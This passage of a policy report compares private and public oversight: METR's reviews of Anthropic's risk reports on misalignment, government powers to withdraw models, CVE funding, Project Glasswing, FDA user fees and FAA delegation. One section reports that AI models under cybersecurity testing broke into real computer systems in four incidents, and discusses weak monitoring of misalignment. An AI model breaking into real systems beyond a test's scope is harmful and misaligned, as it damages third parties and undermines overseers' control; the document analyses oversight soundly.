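The October review examined misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training methods, so the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

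METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access its staff received later that month. It could check the reasoning and read examples Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government that read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring. But METR could not search the company's records for problems that Anthropic had missed or omitted from the report.

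Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not alter any conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic, but it would be unwise to rely on the same restraint when a review threatens a product launch or a stock-market listing.

By November METR had much more access but could show the public less, because Anthropic had redacted parts of the report on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. Disclosure matters more when evidence is ambiguous, because other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

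A further limit is that METR can say a model may have crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, but cannot decide where the threshold should be or what Anthropic must do next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for such research.

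Outside review can also make a company examine itself more carefully. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might have missed it for longer if it had not been preparing transcripts for METR.

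The same case shows that outside evaluators can make mistakes. One evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the open internet. A government that hands testing to private firms therefore needs to supervise those testing firms as well as the developers.

Some critics think these arrangements are worse than useless. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

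The point about authority is hard to answer, because Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The claim about independence is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public on important points. METR's work is better evidence than a company's unreviewed statement, but another organisation must be able to act on it.

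### The power to withdraw a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), also describes how OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

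The government therefore did not need a large testing centre to stop a company from offering a model. The Commerce Department handles export controls, which restrict what American companies may provide to foreigners, in a different office from CAISI, so it can have strong legal powers even if CAISI has too few experts.

A good decision to withdraw the models would have required technical judgements about what they could do that available alternatives could not, and whether withdrawing them would prevent much harm. Officials also needed a reason to think the models were safe enough to return on 1 July. Tests before and after any changes to the safeguards could help to show whether they were, though some of the relevant facts might be secret intelligence about who was using the models.

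The public cannot tell how good these judgements were. CAISI may have tested the models, but by August Congress was asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The decision may have been based on excellent classified evidence, the company's own warnings or very little evidence of any kind.

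Secrecy also makes it harder for the government to improve. If Commerce had published even a short summary, outside experts could have looked for errors and other developers could have learned what to avoid. Companies that know only that the government can withdraw a model have a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but this does not in itself make the model safer.

Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, as METR's reviews suggest. But the government would have to see more than the public does, because a federal official who receives only a redacted report cannot check the evidence before using a power that may cost a company a lot of money. Giving officials the full findings in confidence would address this, and companies would have more reason to agree if the law protected their trade secrets.

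### Regulators that the state licenses

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to combine private expertise with public authority. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they describe a system in which the state licenses private regulators and makes companies buy their services. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of harm.
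2. Private organisations develop rules and tests, and apply for a licence by showing that these achieve the required results.
3. Each AI developer must choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and can take away a licence.

This would change the position of an organisation like METR or Accenture, because a developer could switch to another licensed regulator but would always need one. The private regulators could pay high salaries and adopt new tests faster than a government agency, and competition would encourage them to find cheaper methods that work. They would have more responsibility than ordinary auditors because they would write many of the detailed rules.

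The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the private regulators.

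A simplified calculation shows how much supervision that might take. Suppose a private regulator has *n* equally valuable clients, each worth *C* in income. If it is strict with one of them, it has a chance *r* of losing that client. If it is lenient, it has a chance *q* of losing its licence, and so all its clients. A regulator that cares only about money will be strict when

*r* × *C* < *q* × *n* × *C*, or *q* > *r*/*n*.

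If being strict carries a 40% chance of losing a client, an evaluator with 100 clients gains from being strict as long as the government has more than a 0.4% chance of catching leniency. With only two clients, the chance of being caught must exceed 20%. This calculation leaves out reputation and professional pride, which also encourage strictness. Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so each would be a very important client. For the plan to work, the government must therefore be good at recognising bad evaluations, and evaluators must face a real possibility of losing their licences.

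CAISI could take on this job, which would require fewer people than testing every model itself. It would still need experts who could repeat a sample of the tests, see unredacted evidence and challenge a well-paid private laboratory. It is a weak candidate because it has $10 million a year, no permanent director and a halt on publishing.

### Did private testing weaken the centre?

The new private programmes probably did not cause CAISI's weakness, because the weakness came first. Congress settled the centre's 2026 funding in January. The government fired the centre's new director in April, and the centre had stopped publishing by August. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise their embedded evaluators until September.

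Older voluntary work could have had some influence. Companies and nonprofits were testing models well before 2026, and the first agreements with CAISI were also voluntary, so legislators may have concluded that the problem was under control. But they could also see a larger British institute working with the same companies. The quick changes of director look more like decisions within the administration than a response to METR's work.

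There is also little sign that AI companies wanted the centre to stay small. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may have been partly self-interested, because a national tester could help companies avoid separate rules in each state. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan are drafting a framework that would put CAISI into law and override many state AI laws. A larger federal centre could therefore come with less capacity to regulate in states such as California.

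The companies set up private programmes partly because public testing was absent. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would have preferred government or pooled funding to paying Accenture itself. Security incidents were the more immediate reason. The companies needed people to believe their safety claims, and CAISI could not reassure anyone while its reports remained unpublished.

Crowding out has become a greater risk since the government made private auditing part of its policy. The Accenture deal alone comes to at least $400 million a year, 40 times CAISI's 2026 maximum. A legislator who sees such sums, and six companies with newly hired auditors, could easily decide that the centre doesn't need another $90 million.

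Congress's decision on CAISI's 2027 budget will provide some evidence on whether private money is crowding out public capacity. In June, before the Accord and the embedded programmes existed, the chairman of the House Science Committee supported giving CAISI more than $20 million a year. The case for crowding out will be much stronger if Congress now provides less and members cite the private auditors as a reason. If Congress provides more and gives CAISI access to the auditors' full findings, private money will have helped to build public capacity.

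## Finding and recording software flaws: company programmes and public registers

Companies and governments have shared the work of software security for more than 25 years, far longer than they have tested AI models. Companies, researchers and volunteers find and repair most flaws, and the American government pays for the registers that people worldwide use to track them. In 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find, but people still spend a lot of time checking reports, agreeing on repairs and installing them.

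### From a flaw to a fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take over a computer. Whoever finds one usually tells the software's maintainers privately, so that they can release a fix, called a patch, before criminals learn about it. Some maintainers work for large companies, but volunteers often maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

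| Step | Who does it | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, companies and, increasingly, AI models | Mostly private |
| Reporting it | The finder tells the maintainer, sometimes through a coordinator | Mostly private |
| Numbering it | The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme | The American government pays, and private bodies do much of the work |
| Describing it | The National Vulnerability Database | Public |
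| Writing a patch | The maintainer | Mostly private |
| Installing the patch | Everyone who runs the software | Both |

The CVE programme gives each software flaw a number, so that a hospital that gets its vulnerability scanner from one company and its security warnings from another can tell when both refer to the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a contract with the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hundreds of approved organisations issue the numbers, including many software companies that number flaws in their own products.

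NIST, the standards agency that also houses the federal AI testing centre, runs the National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts add information to CVE records about how severe each flaw is and which products it affects. In early 2024 NIST cut back this work sharply, and thousands of records piled up without that information.

A listing in either register does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw. CISA keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are already using, and it can order civilian federal agencies to fix those by a deadline. A private company can ignore the list unless some other law applies to it.

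### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding for CVE would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. That state funding came so close to lapsing counts against the division-of-labour argument, which assumes that the state is the dependable partner.

Several groups had alternatives ready or produced them quickly:

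- Members of CVE's own board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that hoped to take over the programme and pay for it from several sources.
- VulnCheck, an American company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reserved 1,000 CVE numbers to hand out if the official supply stopped.
- Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, started a system called GCVE, in which organisations issue numbers without depending on a central office.
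- The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. EU law had required one before the crisis.

None of these was a full replacement. The European database draws heavily on CVE records, so it would have lost much of its material if CVE had stopped. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticise CVE as a single point of failure. Rival registers would address that criticism, but they could also give one flaw several numbers, which is the confusion CVE was set up to end.

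The American government still supports the register through CISA. In September 2026 a senior official said the agency would sustain it "into the foreseeable future" (Starks 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*), though CISA's own budget is under pressure. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta 2026) describes a proposal to write that role into law through the 2027 defence bill. When Congress examined the programme in August, officials warned that rigid rules could limit its ability to adapt (DiMolfetta 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

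CISA also shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to roughly 2,400 by the end of that year. For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut almost $500 million from the agency's budget of about $3 billion, and a House committee proposed a cut of about $135 million instead. Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of CISA's vulnerability response work, decided to leave in the autumn of 2026 after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Her departure may be ordinary turnover, but it removed an experienced manager in the register's busiest year so far. Starks notes that the budget cuts have led some experts to ask whether another organisation should take over CVE.

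Company programmes did not cause these losses. Most of the staff left in 2025, during the administration's wider cuts to the federal workforce, and the largest company programme did not begin until April 2026.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

People and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. O'Flaherty's article of 19 November still gave a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year.

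The rate was also rising. Starks counts just over 67,000 CVE records by mid-September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 93,450 by 9 November. If the two counts are comparable, the average rose from about 260 new records a day before mid-September to about 490 a day afterwards. If an analyst needed half an hour to check and describe each record (an invented figure), 490 a day would occupy about 43 people full time.

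More records do not automatically make anyone safer. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable identifier. A company with thousands of programs must then check by hand whether a warning applies to its software. NIST's analysts used to fill many of these gaps, and in August the agency asked the public how to modernise the database, as Edwards (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*.

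CISA's September plan calls for better governance, wider participation, better data systems and more reliable records. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck thinks CISA and the CVE programme are well placed to set and enforce standards for records, but she complains that they don't publish measurements they could already make. She wants the public database to improve even though VulnCheck sells data that is more valuable when the public database is poor.

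### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use its Mythos model before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

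Only the donations can pay salaries. At $150,000 a year each, $4 million would employ about 27 people for one year. By November, Anthropic had sent reports to 680 open-source projects, and $4 million split evenly among them would be less than $6,000 per project.

The project has two parts, and outsiders can measure only one. Partners search their own software and patch it themselves. By June about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws, a figure from Anthropic that Davison (2026) repeats in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and for that part it publishes a dashboard and a ledger. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on the dashboard for 2 November:

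| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes in the ledger. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, which gives about 0.6%. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because the larger number includes every crash and hypothesis the model produced. Among flaws reported to maintainers, the share fixed is about 4% by Garrity's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

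The two counts may differ because Anthropic reveals details in the ledger only after a waiting period, so a fix could reach the dashboard total first. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) also checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of it is justified. One reason is that the ledger never includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products.

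Garrity's reading of the duplicates is also doubtful. He took the rise in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. The rise therefore suggests that Anthropic sorted its results badly before reporting them, a different fault that still wastes maintainers' time.

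His claim about scale is better supported. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's 93,450 CVE records, or about 0.5%, which shows that Glasswing has so far contributed very little to the large number of new records in the register. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws, but this proves little, since attackers can't use a flaw that someone patches in time.

### Help or overload

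Glasswing's findings have piled up faster than maintainers can patch them. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more each day, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to work through the 4,458 reports still without a patch, even if Anthropic sent no new ones. This isn't a forecast, because some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or unimportant, and maintainers may get faster with AI's help.

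Anthropic had its own backlog at an earlier stage. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service lets projects request free scans. Anthropic has also sent many findings directly to maintainers, some of whom asked for everything it had. These direct reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports by November, and the outside firms had not independently checked them.

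Skipping that check moves the work to the people with the least money, because volunteer maintainers have to read a wrong report before they can reject it. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program used on a great many devices. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. Anthropic puts the share of real findings at 94.2%, but that figure covers only findings the outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer would not bother to fix. Curl is only one project and may not be typical.

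This delay has partly protected the public registers. The 5,087 reports in Anthropic's November total had produced only 230 CVE records. If all 37,966 possible flaws became records, they would add about 40% to the number that VulnCheck counted for the year. Most probably won't, but a company that solves its own checking problem could quickly create a checking problem for CISA and NIST.

Free scanning can be very valuable to a weak state. One of the serious flaws in Anthropic's ledger was in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to keep their data. Few of those ministries could have paid for such a search. They still need a warning they can understand and technicians to install the patch. A public register in another country can supply the warning if its entries are good enough.

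### Who learns first

Anthropic learns of these flaws first, then the security firms it hires, then the maintainers. Many confirmed flaws have not reached the maintainers because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them all. This collection of flaws would be very useful to a spy or a thief, and no public authority controls it.

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish details for defenders after 30 days if the flaw is serious and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released, if sooner. The previous limit was 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows extensions and sets a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy does not commit Anthropic to telling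 any government first.

There are good reasons to leave governments out at this stage. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret so they can use them, and maintainers can start repairs without an official's help. But until a cybersecurity agency hears of a flaw, it cannot warn a power company or ask which hospitals run the software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a middle course. From September 2026, manufacturers must tell public authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. The rule would not cover most of the flaws Glasswing finds, because nobody is exploiting them yet.

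Anthropic lets outsiders check its conduct later. For each flaw it plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed them. A regulator could use a record like this to find out how long a company had held on to a flaw, and Garrity needed Anthropic's record to make his critical count.

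### If the funder leaves

If the American government stopped paying for CVE, there would be months of confusion. But the old records would survive because they are public, and the many organisations that issue CVE numbers could carry on under another coordinator.

Glasswing would leave less behind. The patches and the reports that maintainers had already received would remain, but the unreported findings would stay with Anthropic, and a hash is no use to a maintainer without the details behind it. Projects that had come to rely on free scans would have to buy them or find another donor. Anthropic has already merged the programme with another, creating three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

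A company could reduce this risk cheaply by agreeing in advance to give its unreported findings to a public coordinator if it ended the programme. The coordinator would need enough staff to handle thousands of findings at once, which would be hard for an agency that has just lost almost a third of its workforce.

### Britain pays for its own search

Britain responded to the same surge with public money. On 24 October 2026, the government announced a package that included £130 million for cyber defence (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Of this, £70 million will set up a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The other £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield, a programme to build AI agents that detect and respond to attacks. British AI and security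 companies will receive £25 million of that through a challenge fund.

Visible failures seem to have helped prompt Britain's spending on a national cyber shield. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that flaws known as PHP2Shell had pushed government websites across Europe offline that week. AI tools had also found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of Britain's public sector. Company work may have contributed too, since companies had used their own models to show how many flaws a search could find. But Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that the government had been planning the shield since at least April, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked AI companies to help build it. This looks more like crowding in than crowding out, although nobody can say how much Britain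 would have spent without the companies' example.

The new centre's £70 million was then worth about $92 million, close to the face value of Anthropic's credits. The government can spend the money on staff, decide what they search first and keep what they find. It might prioritise flaws in a water company's control system, which a search of popular open-source code might never find.

The centre may still depend on foreign companies for its best tools. A minister defended the spending by saying that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The White House had just shown the risk of such reliance in September, when it asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. Stan notes that the government has not said when the tools will be in use or how far they will act without human supervision.

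*UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) argues that success depends on execution as well as technology. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames decades of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. A longer list of software flaws will do little to protect a hospital that can't afford to replace its old software. The money Stan describes goes to finding weaknesses and defending against attacks, so hospitals and councils may have to pay for most of the repairs from their existing budgets.

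## Industry-paid regulators: drug review fees and delegated aircraft certification

Britain is using taxes to pay for its search for software flaws. In the United States, industry pays for much of the checking of new medicines and aircraft. Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses the money to hire reviewers. Boeing employs engineers who certify its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both regulators get more checking done than Congress pays for, but most of the people who do the FAA's checking work for the company that makes the aircraft.

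### What drug companies pay

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay for more reviewers and the FDA would commit to deadlines in return. Congress has renewed the Act every five years since.

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the rates for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026:

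| Fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| Application that needs no clinical data | $2,300,376 |
| Annual fee for each approved product | $416,857 |

The annual fees are meant to bring in 80% of the money. Companies pay no application fee for a drug that treats only a rare disease, and a small business can ask for a waiver on its first application. In 2025 companies paid for the equivalent of 68 full applications, while another 51 were free.

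A drug company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval, and the FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug. Approving more drugs also does not enlarge the FDA's budget, because the law sets a target for total fee revenue and the agency divides that target among the companies. The fees therefore give the FDA little direct financial reason to approve a drug.

User fees do make FDA dependent on the industry as a whole. Fees covered 7% of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* puts the share for 2025 at 77%, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion.

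### The minimum-funding rule

Congress wanted the fees to add to public money, so the FDA can collect and spend them only in years when it spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The 1997 figure was $148 million, which the adjustment had raised to $288 million by 2025. The FDA spent $399 million that year.

Let *A* be the public money spent on drug review, *M* the minimum and *F* the fees. The programme's total budget is

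*A* + *F* if *A* ≥ *M*, but only *A* if *A* < *M*.

With the 2025 figures, in millions of dollars, this gives:

| | Actual spending | Public money cut to the minimum | Public money cut $1 below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | 399 | 288 | 288 |
| Fees the FDA can use | 1,360 | 1,360 | 0 |
| Total | 1,759 | 1,647 | 288 |

The government could have saved at most $111 million, or about 8 cents for each dollar of fees, without losing any fees. Saving one more dollar would have cost the programme $1.36 billion in fees. Sav's estimate for American public colleges, which had no such protection in his study, was 83 cents for each donated dollar.

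The rule prevents deep cuts in public funding but does not require it to grow with the workload. Companies paid an average of $66 million a year from 1993 to 1997 and $1.46 billion in 2025, a more than tenfold rise after inflation. Public spending on drug review rose only about 39% after inflation from 1997 to 2025. Nobody knows whether Congress would have paid for more of that growth if the companies had not. Congress had not funded similar growth before 1992, which suggests that the fees mostly paid for reviewers the FDA would otherwise have lacked.

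A second, much looser test applies to the FDA's whole budget for salaries and expenses. The minimum for 2025 was $1.6 billion and Congress provided $3.5 billion, so it could have halved that budget and still met the test.

In April 2025 the FDA began laying off about 3,500 people, including many of the staff who negotiate the fees, as Gaffney (2025) reported in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy*. Layoffs endanger the fees because a smaller staff spends less public money, and the fee programmes require a minimum level of that spending. An official quoted in Axios' *FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs* (2025) could not see how the agency would reach the minimum, and FDA lawyers had advised that continuing the work without reaching it would be unlawful. The drug programme finished the year well above its minimum, but the rule has a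 weakness, because even a small shortfall would shut down most of the programme.

The rule protects spending on reviews, but it can also shift cuts to other parts of the regulator. When the House of Representatives proposed a budget for 2026, FDA employees worried that they might have to cut work that fees do not support to keep spending enough on reviews, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026 Funding*.

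### Staff and speed

The fees helped the FDA hire more staff. Its main drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The whole review programme, which also covers vaccines and other biological products, used the equivalent of 4,461 full-time staff in 2021 and 5,153 in 2025. The 2025 figure may not fully reflect the layoffs, because the FDA counts paid leave as hours worked.

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that in February 2026 the drug companies' negotiators asked why payroll spending on the drug review programme had risen in a year of large staff cuts. Such questions from the companies that pay the fees can help prevent waste, but it is awkward for a regulator to explain its staffing to the companies it regulates.

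The average review time also fell, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the extra staff from that of the deadlines, or either from other changes during the decade.

The deadlines are goals that the FDA agrees to meet for 90% of applications. The goal is six months for a "priority" drug, which offers a significant improvement on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was originally 12 months and was shortened to 10 after 1997. If the agency misses the goals, it could lose fee money at the next renewal.

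### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published evidence that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter corrected the errors and stood by the conclusion, but said the agency's own records contained errors too. In the corrected figures, the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of being flagged for a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

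*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and larger analysis, began by examining when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the fee system, the approval rate in the sixth month, just before the deadline, was about eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the fee system there was no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came at 12 months when that was the deadline, and moved to the tenth month when the deadline did. That shift is hard to explain without the deadlines.

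They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. A drug the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Its odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 5% of other drugs later needed a black box warning, about 15% of the deadline drugs would have needed one.

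Carpenter and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers skimp on the last stage of a review, when they settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage risks. Alternatively, reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and take until the deadline over difficult ones, which would have caused more trouble anyway. The study controls for the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience, but it cannot measure everything that makes an application difficult.

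In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the analysis omits obvious factors and has several clear data errors. When they corrected the data and added other factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply, so they were defending their agency, while Carpenter was defending his own earlier finding.

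There is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when drugs were approved, but the evidence that they made drugs less safe is disputed. Even if they did, faster approval helps patients who would otherwise have waited, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm. Any such risk comes from the deadlines attached to the fees. A legislature could charge the same fees without setting deadlines, although companies would then have less reason to support the fees.

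### Who negotiates the terms

Before each renewal, the FDA and industry representatives negotiate what the agency will do in return for the fees. Congress must then pass a new law, and has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. The Congressional Research Service notes that many people regard the renewal as "must pass" legislation because the FDA relies heavily on the money.

The latest round of fee negotiations took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups met separately with the agency. At their last meeting, according to FDA minutes, they asked for short briefings on the technical material and for the text of the proposed changes to the law. The FDA agreed only to consider both requests. Groups that are still asking to see the text have much less influence than those that helped negotiate it. Gibson Dunn's *FDA's User Fee Programs at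 a Crossroads* notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has criticised the fees for the role they give industry and has voted against fee bills.

The expiry date gives the companies much of their bargaining power. If Congress rejects the package and passes nothing else, the programme loses more than three-quarters of its money. Some of the FDA's other fees are permanent. Making the drug fees permanent too would reduce the companies' bargaining power, but Congress would then have fewer occasions to look closely at the agency.

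The negotiations have covered what the fees can be spent on as well as the speed of reviews. The first law limited the fees to work between a company's application and the FDA's decision. Later renewals let the agency spend them on safety after a drug goes on sale, including systems for collecting reports of side effects. Industry money now supports work that may lead to a warning on a profitable drug or its removal from the market.

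The current law expires in September 2027. The FDA published its proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter* reports that the deadlines for reviewing new drugs would stay the same.

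One proposed change would relieve some of the pressure from those deadlines by letting the FDA extend its deadline once, by three months, while a company responds to problems that inspectors find at a factory before approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) also describes an outside study of how the agency conducts its first review of each drug, meant to reduce the companies' main complaints, which are avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions. The study could usefully also examine whether drugs approved just before the deadline cause more harm.

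Congress will also have to decide on proposed changes to the fees themselves. A company would pay half the application fee if it ran at least one early trial in the United States, and only American companies could get the small-business waiver. These changes would in effect use the regulator's income for industrial policy, and could lower revenue from some applications without making any drug easier to review.

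### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA has long relied on private engineers to check that aircraft meet its rules. It used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. Since 2009 it has authorised Boeing to run a certification unit inside the company. Boeing originally chose the unit's members, and company managers supervised them. Boeing pays the unit members' salaries, so no money passes through the government.

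At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this unit, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. If all 45 had spent a full working year of 1,800 hours on oversight alone, they could have given each Boeing employee about one hour a week. They had less time than that because the office also did its own certification work.

The FAA could not easily have done all the certification work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation across the industry would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency was defending its methods and may have overestimated, but even half that many engineers would be hard to hire because companies pay them better.

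### How the FAA lost track of the flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. The FAA's understanding of it fell behind in stages:

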